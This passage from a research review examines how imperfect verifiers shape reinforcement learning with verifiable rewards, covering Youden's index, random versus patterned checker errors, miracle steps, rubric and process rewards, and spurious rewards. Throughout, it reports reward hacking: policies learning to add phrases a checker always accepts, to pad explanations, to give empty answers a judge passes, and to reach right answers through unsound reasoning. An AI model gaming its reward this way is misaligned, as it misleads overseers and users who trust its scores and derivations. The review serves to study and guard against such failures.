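The explanation is plausible but fits the results only roughly. In the multiplication experiments, training mostly suppressed errors specific to single prompts, whereas Zhang found that such errors neither grew nor shrank. Differences in the learning rate, the penalty for moving away from the base model, or how often the base model already cheated could also explain why the results differ. Nobody has measured the effective share of accepting prompts in either setting. Li and colleagues propose starting with the programs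 that Zhang's models wrote, which are public.

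## Random and systematic errors in the checker

Whether a wrong answer spreads in training depends on how many prompts the checker accepts it for and on whether the policy can learn to produce it by writing in a particular way. Many experiments leave out the second factor because they reverse the checker's verdicts at random, and their results look reassuring. Experiments in which the errors follow a pattern have had much worse outcomes, sometimes with fewer errors at the start.

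### The same error rate with and without a pattern

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, at random, and the policy answers correctly 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. On average, a correct answer then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42 and a wrong one has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28. With a perfect verifier, the advantages would be 0.6 and −0.4. The errors shrink both to 0.7 of their size, but training still favors correct answers.

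Statisticians call this factor Youden's index:

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted) = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

If the policy is correct a fraction c of the time, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.7c, so the advantage is 0.7(1 − c) for a correct answer and −0.7c for an incorrect one. The factor of 0.7 does not depend on c.

In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, wrong answers take over if J is negative, and the policy drifts if J is zero. Any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy. In that case noise changes only how long training takes, though the delay can be long. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the share falls only as 1/t, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a hundred times as long instead of ten.

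Now suppose the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong answers, but they are exactly the ones that open with a certain phrase.

| Answer | Share of responses | Advantage, random errors | Advantage, phrase always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 12% | −0.28 | +0.52 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 48% | −0.28 | −0.48 |

J is still 0.7, and the average advantage of a wrong answer is still −0.28. But a wrong answer with the phrase now earns 1, more than the 0.9 a correct answer earns on average, so a policy maximises reward by always using the phrase. Plain gradient steps would still favour correct answers at first, because they are more common than wrong answers with the phrase. As the phrase spreads, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers. Once every wrong answer contains the phrase, the verifier accepts them all, and J is 0.9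 − 1 = −0.1.

### How much random error training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with randomly reversed verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But the noisy runs did not match the run with correct verdicts within the two passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the score was 20.8 with correct verdicts, while at J = 0.3 it was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. They also point out that Rad's own theory predicts that noise changes the final model when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model.

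Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Their code added noise by reversing the test results for a whole group of responses with a fixed probability. They scored the model on 90 other problems without reversing any results. Its score was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training without noise. Compared with training without noise, noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 0.01, 30% lowered it by 0.02, and 40% lowered it much more. These estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 0.029 worse to 0.018 better.

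Reversing the verdicts on a whole group of responses is a mild error because it exactly reverses every advantage in the group. At 20% noise, four groups still push the model the right way for every one that pushes it the wrong way. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of responses separately, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. They also drew new noise each time a problem came up, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) studied such persistent errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

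Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were incorrect. Each judge was used in one run, so this is only weak evidence that a judge's errors behave differently from random ones.

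Some evidence of tolerance may reflect the models and benchmarks more than the training method. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In theory, a model should learn nothing from random rewards, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 used a Qwen model.

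#### Whether more computing makes up for the errors

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They separately varied how often the checker accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, from 0 to 50%, and used 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt. More responses helped at every noise level, but the noisy runs still did worse than clean runs of the same size. In the equation fitted to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results, going from 8 responses to 32 adds about 7 points of accuracy. In a separate test, training with 64 responses per prompt and 30% errors of both kinds beat training with 4 responses and a perfect checker. Extra computing can therefore recover some accuracy, but in that test it took 16 times as many responses per prompt.

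Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that wrongful rejections do more harm than wrongful acceptances, but their equations give this little support. For the larger model, a 30% rate of either error alone *raises* predicted accuracy by roughly 8 points, which may mean that a simple curve fits the results badly. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the equations contradict the conclusion: a 30% rate of wrongful acceptances lowers predicted accuracy by 6 points, while the same rate of wrongful rejections lowers it by 2. Each setting had only one run. Rad's experiment also found wrongful acceptances more harmful, so it is not clear which kind of random error is worse.

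### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new problems.

| Verifier's error | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
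|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
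| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%. The patterned rejections did almost none, because the models learned to avoid the marker. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later. If a verifier rejects every correct answer to a certain kind of problem, however, the model has no way around the error and can't learn anything from those problems.

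Patterned acceptances were worse. In two cases, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word, either "Certainly" or "python", and the effect depended on what else the model did when it used the word. The model trained with "Certainly" was right more than half the time because it usually went on to solve the problem. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response passed, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped early. The model trained with "python" was almost never right, because it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Training rewarded this instead of arithmetic, and the model lost the ability it had started with.

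Egashira and colleagues measure the difference by a phrase's conditional advantage, meaning the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the phrase. They then tried 51 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase that always passes | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
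| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that tends to appear in correct answers becomes more common as they do, and learning then stalls. A phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers can ruin the model if it is common at the start. If it is rarer, training on correct answers tends to remove it before it can spread. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the checker error tied to that word had no effect on it.

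The error rate alone would not have predicted these results. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models did worse. How reliably a trick works also matters. When responses containing "python" passed only half the time, the models did not exploit the error, because correct answers received more reward.

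These experiments used artificial errors and a simple task, which made it possible to isolate the effects of the errors. The same three outcomes (delay, a plateau and collapse) appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Verifiers for mathematics

Rule-based programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that at least 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct, but that they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers.

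Small differences in set-up greatly change how many correct answers a verifier accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were equivalent to the answer key. Spaces and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. The audit also found a systematic error in one verifier, which accepted integers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

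*TinyV* (2025) examined how wrongful rejections slow training by leaving more groups with no accepted response. Of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Using a small language model to recheck answers that the rules rejected raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

Language models recognise more ways of writing an answer, but they also accept more wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their J values, about 0.90 and 0.50, are both positive, so either verifier could train a good policy if the errors were random.

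Model judges make systematic errors. Some accept a response that consists only of a colon. In one training run, 94% of responses came to contain only the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A model can give an empty response to any prompt, so empty responses resemble the shared wrong answers that spread most in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Retraining the judge on known tricks prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found other tricks that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

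Testing a verifier on a fixed set of answers can mislead about how well it will work in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed data but easier to exploit in training. A trained verifier that classifies answers instead of writing out a judgement resisted the exploits.

Wrong answer keys cause another kind of damage. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. Such a key gives the policy no general trick to learn, but it reinforces mistakes the policy already tends to make.

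### Measuring the damage exactly

With real tasks, it is often hard to know how far a verifier's scores are from the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the truth for every response. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model must explain the decision in two to four sentences.

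There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can check them all. For each decision it finds every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, and from which nothing can be removed. An explanation is faithful here if it cites the features that really determined the rules' decision. (This is separate from whether it reflects the model's own reasoning.)

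The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Suppose the rules block an action only because the user has not logged in and the data would go to a public website. An explanation that cites just those two features scores 1. One that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.33.

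#### Seven flawed verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed versions of this verifier:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features settle the decision, but does not penalise irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only verifier leaves out precision.
- The noisy verifier misreads whether the explanation cites each feature, with a fixed probability.
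- The coarse verifier cannot tell some related features apart.
- The outdated verifier lacks one of the rules.
- The judge uses a language model to identify the cited features.

Before training, the team audited the verifiers on prepared explanations that were faithful, incomplete or padded with irrelevant features. The selection error is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. It was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier, which cannot detect padding. The team also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

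The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every response without affecting training. The table uses a second audit that the team ran after these training runs. It covered all seven verifiers on the kinds of rules used in training. When a cell has two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Scores on average | True score after training (0.731 before) |
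|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | too high | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | too low | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | too low | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
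| Judge | 0.090 | too low | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier produced reward hacking in the strict sense. In the first run, it gave the trained model an average score of 0.940 on new rules, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, and it scored 1.0 with the sufficiency verifier but 0.55 with the exact one. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would have missed the problem. Training with the recall-only verifier also led to padding.

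The outcome-only verifier failed in another way, because nearly every response stated the right decision from the start and so earned full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the responses in the group had the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Its true score hardly changed, while training with the exact verifier raised it by 11 to 17 points.

Random misreading did more harm here than in most experiments with random verdicts. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the verifier misread at least one of the ten in about 80% of explanations. Youden's index does not apply, because the errors do not shrink all differences in score by the same factor. The harm also depended on the optimiser. In an earlier set-up that did not limit the size of updates, the same noise reduced the true score to 0.083.

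The outdated verifier gave scores that were far too low, but it usually ranked explanations correctly, and ranking is what matters for GRPO-style training. The model trained with the judge did about as well as the one trained with the exact verifier, although the judge initially gave higher scores and the team had informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit had found few ranking errors.

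#### What held up when the team repeated it

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact training, as

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which rewards within the group differed. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. It predicts less than half of the loss with the outcome-only verifier.

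The team chose the formula after seeing these results, so a second implementation with different software, two models and several training set-ups was a better test. Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven, and always increased the number of cited features. As before, verifiers that scored too high did more damage for a given selection error.

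The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The team tested whether the number of trained weights, their numerical precision or the compression of the base model explained the difference, and none did. The prediction that a more capable starting model would be easier to corrupt did hold. After more preliminary training, the damage to one model rose from 0.017 to 0.087. An attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory.

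The team also converted 14 real access policies into the same format. No verifier clearly harmed training on them, mainly because the task was so easy that even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The model that had learned to pad on the artificial rules kept padding on the real ones, citing almost every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones. It had the highest average score of the six models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error.

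## Mathematics: right answers and valid reasoning

Most verifiers for mathematics compare only the final answer with a key, so a response that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes earns full reward. Whether this counts as an accepted error depends on the task. The mistake is harmless if the user needs only the number, but not if they want to rely on the derivation or use the method on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. So it matters whether a reward that ignores the derivation can still improve derivations.

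### Why sound reasoning should become more common

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it can. They count reasoning as correct, or sound, if it is logically accurate and complete. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β, and α is greater than β.
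3. Each group of responses contains both right and wrong answers, and is large enough for its average reward to be close to the policy's true success rate.
4. Sound reasoning therefore has a positive advantage on average, and unsound reasoning a negative one.
5. GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more common.

If a share c of responses is sound, the average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting this from α and β gives average advantages of (1 − c)(α − β) for sound reasoning and −c(α − β) for unsound reasoning.

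Suppose 30% of responses are sound, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%. The average reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.41 = +0.49 for sound responses and 0.2 − 0.41 = −0.21 for unsound ones. Wen and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which roughly doubles both numbers here without changing their signs. The table shows what happens as unsound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

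| Success rate of unsound reasoning | Average reward | Advantage, sound | Advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | +0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | −0.035 | +0.015 |

The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which is plausible for most problems but can fail. A model that remembers the answer can give it after invalid reasoning, while a careful derivation may contain a slip or run out of tokens. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their premise has exceptions and that training could reinforce bad reasoning in those cases.

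The advantages are also averages, and some kinds of unsound reasoning do much better than others. Suppose that in the first row of the table, 10% of all responses jump to a remembered answer and are always right. The other unsound responses are then right only about 7% of the time. Responses that jump to the answer have an advantage of 1 − 0.41 = +0.59, higher than that of sound reasoning, even though unsound reasoning as a whole still has −0.21.

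Wen and colleagues use the same argument to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer in training. If long responses are right more often than short ones, they have a positive advantage. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows that the argument applies to any property that goes along with right answers, not just soundness.

They also repeated a published training run on a 32-billion-parameter model and had another language model judge the reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training, which supports the theory. But after 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. The reward can no longer correct such flaws once every response to a question passes.

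### New solutions, or the same ones more often

Even if sound reasoning becomes more common, the model may only be using solutions the base model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

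A made-up test with two problems shows how the two can come apart:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes good reasoning easier to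 sample but does not create new reasoning, whereas a model can acquire new reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

If training only filtered out rejected answers, that would explain the gain in pass@1 but not why the model can no longer solve some problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes these losses to the base model's low success rate on those problems. Training can settle on a wrong approach before a right answer appears in the samples.

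#### Counting only sound solutions

In mathematics, lucky guesses can count as successes under pass@k. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems their models had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. This is good evidence that the base model was not just guessing, but it covers few problems.

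Wen and colleagues instead changed the measure. Their CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning) counts a problem as solved only if one of the K responses has both a right answer and sound reasoning. If G responses include D that meet both conditions, the chance that a random K of them include at least one is

1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses have the right answer but only 4 of those have sound reasoning. With K = 100, pass@K is about 99% and CoT-Pass@K is 34%.

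On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model now led the base model at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on problems with whole-number answers did not prepare it for physics questions with free-form answers.

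The judge in this comparison was an 8-billion-parameter language model, which checked each response several times. Wen and colleagues reviewed some of its verdicts by hand and found it fairly reliable. A formal proof checker would be stricter, but it would need the whole argument to be written in a formal language.

#### Follow-ups in 2026

The base model's score also depends on how it is run. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) applied a measure like that of Wen and colleagues to 50 hard problems, with 192 samples for each. In one count, the base model produced a sound solution to 10% of the problems when it answered directly and to 50% in extended-thinking mode. The versions trained with reinforcement learning scored between 46% and 60%. Someone who compared them only with the 10% figure would credit training with an ability that the base model also shows in extended-thinking mode.

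Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem and divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the reverse.

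With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models could use up to 64,000 tokens, most of that gap disappeared. In all 16 cases where the starting model nearly always finished within the training limit, reliability on physics problems rose, by an average of about 3 points.

Reach never added more than 2.1 points. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% held up. These results support Yue and colleagues. For this report's question, though, the gain in reliability matters more than the lack of reach, because a model that is right more often on problems it could already solve has improved. But Yang scored final answers, so the gain does not show that the derivations became sounder.

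*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found more than redistribution. It tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so a falling pass@256 can hide real learning. Yue and colleagues thought that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities. Their results come from particular training runs on open models and don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

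### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for the final answer only. They compared its standard score, which counts right answers, with a verified score that also requires a sound solution. On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the standard score was 31.2 points higher than the verified score of 26.7%.

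Four annotators sorted the flaws in its right answers on four benchmarks into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
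| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A miracle step is a more serious flaw than a missing check that x is not zero, because the check can be added in one line but a miracle step leaves no argument to repair.

Mang and colleagues suspected that when a model uses a miracle step, it can already produce the answer without reasoning. They tested this by making the model answer without any reasoning and looking at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where its reasoning had other flaws. On an AIME problem, 64 blind guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Memorisation of answers during pretraining is a likely explanation,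 but the evidence is only a correlation, and the model may also be good at estimating roughly what the answer should be.

A remembered answer does not track the truth, but it still earns the reward because the numbers in a training problem stay the same.

The leading models of 2025 also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only with unsound reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions are easier than most to answer correctly with unsound reasoning, so the rates would be lower on ordinary ones.

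#### Grading the whole solution

Mang and colleagues then replaced the reward with a rubric-based score. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, listing what a sound solution must establish, and a small model trained to apply the rubrics scored each solution from 0 to 10. Training with this reward raised the verified score on the AIME from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer derivations with more room for small mistakes.

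The worked example shows why such a reward can help. If right answers with unsound reasoning received no reward, the average reward would fall from 0.41 to 0.27. The advantage of jumping to a remembered answer would fall from +0.59 to −0.27, while the advantage of sound reasoning would rise to +0.63.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the grader, and decided which solutions counted as sound in the final test, so a model could improve on this test by learning what Gemini scores highly. The team compared Gemini's verdicts with human experts' verdicts and found good agreement, with no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But the small grader was less accurate than Gemini, and policies can learn to exploit rubrics as well as answer keys.

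#### Grading each step

Process rewards score the individual steps of a solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test problems and the number of valid derivations in a sample of 45.

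| Reward | Accuracy | Valid derivations |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |

According to the paper's abstract, the steps-only reward produced more valid steps and higher accuracy, but the paper's table shows that it produced the fewest valid derivations. The model tended to write long, self-contradictory solutions. Matching intermediate numbers is another extensional check, since a step can contain the right number without following from the step before. The sample is too small to rank the rewards confidently by validity, but it gives no reason to assume that rewarding steps makes the reasoning sound.

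A learned model can judge steps more flexibly, but it may also give high scores to fluent mistakes. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a policy had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy assumed all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument looked orderly, and the step grader gave it 0.736 out of 1.

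The paper corrects this by subtracting the average process score of the wrong answers in the group, which was 0.643 here. The wrong solution then gets a bonus of only 0.093, and the bonuses for all the wrong answers average zero. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for one trained on final answers alone. The paper measured only whether answers were right, so it is evidence that process scores help models learn, but it doesn't show whether they make derivations more valid.

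### Rewards unrelated to correctness

The studies above assume that scores rise because the reward favours right answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Change in score (points) |
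|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

If most of the responses rewarded by coin toss were right, most of the penalised ones were right too, and the two effects cancel on average. The correctness of the rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain the coin-toss result.

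Shao and colleagues looked instead at what the model already did before training. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code that it could not run and made up the output. The responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. At first, all the rewards made code more common, and the coin-toss reward eventually raised its share to more than 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. The same opening lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models.

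Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that passed any response containing "python" ruined two models' performance at arithmetic. When Shao and colleagues also rewarded that word alone, Qwen2.5-Math improved. The same faulty reward can help one model and harm another because a habit that correlates with right answers in one can correlate with wrong answers in the other.

#### How a coin toss could help

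Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so a 20% limit lets a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 rise to only 0.012. Random updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

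Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the MATH-500 test problems were already in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given only the first 60% of each problem, the model gave the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2% on a benchmark released after the model. They then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have encountered before. Rewards for right answers improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged its performance.

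Wu and colleagues add that the usual chat format lowers the base model's score, so part of the apparent gain comes from the model getting used to the format. Shao and colleagues had also found much smaller effects on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the models. On that test, rewards other than the one for right answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but later papers dispute that it explains all of it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports such effects on tasks without signs of contamination, provided the model was already good at them. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They also calculate that clipping provides no useful signal itself and mainly makes the policy less varied, which does not guarantee better answers. In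 *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effects of random rewards differed sharply depending on whether meaningless prompts came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt can therefore bring out useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

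Whatever the mechanism, a rise in score is weak evidence that training selected for truth. Better evidence comes from comparing it with the rise in a run whose reward contains no information about correctness. Rewarding right answers raised the MATH-500 score by 29 points, but that was only about 8 points more than in such a run. Shao and colleagues recommend these runs as a routine control, along with tests on several model families.

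### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting is the most useful of these substitutes for an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the policy answers a problem many times, and each response earns a reward if it agrees with the most common answer. This method therefore works on unsolved problems. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) reports that it raised scores by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks.

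Voting over sampled answers works because right answers agree while wrong ones often differ. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten mistakes, the right answer wins easily. But a common mistake can also win. When *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem, very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between could be either.

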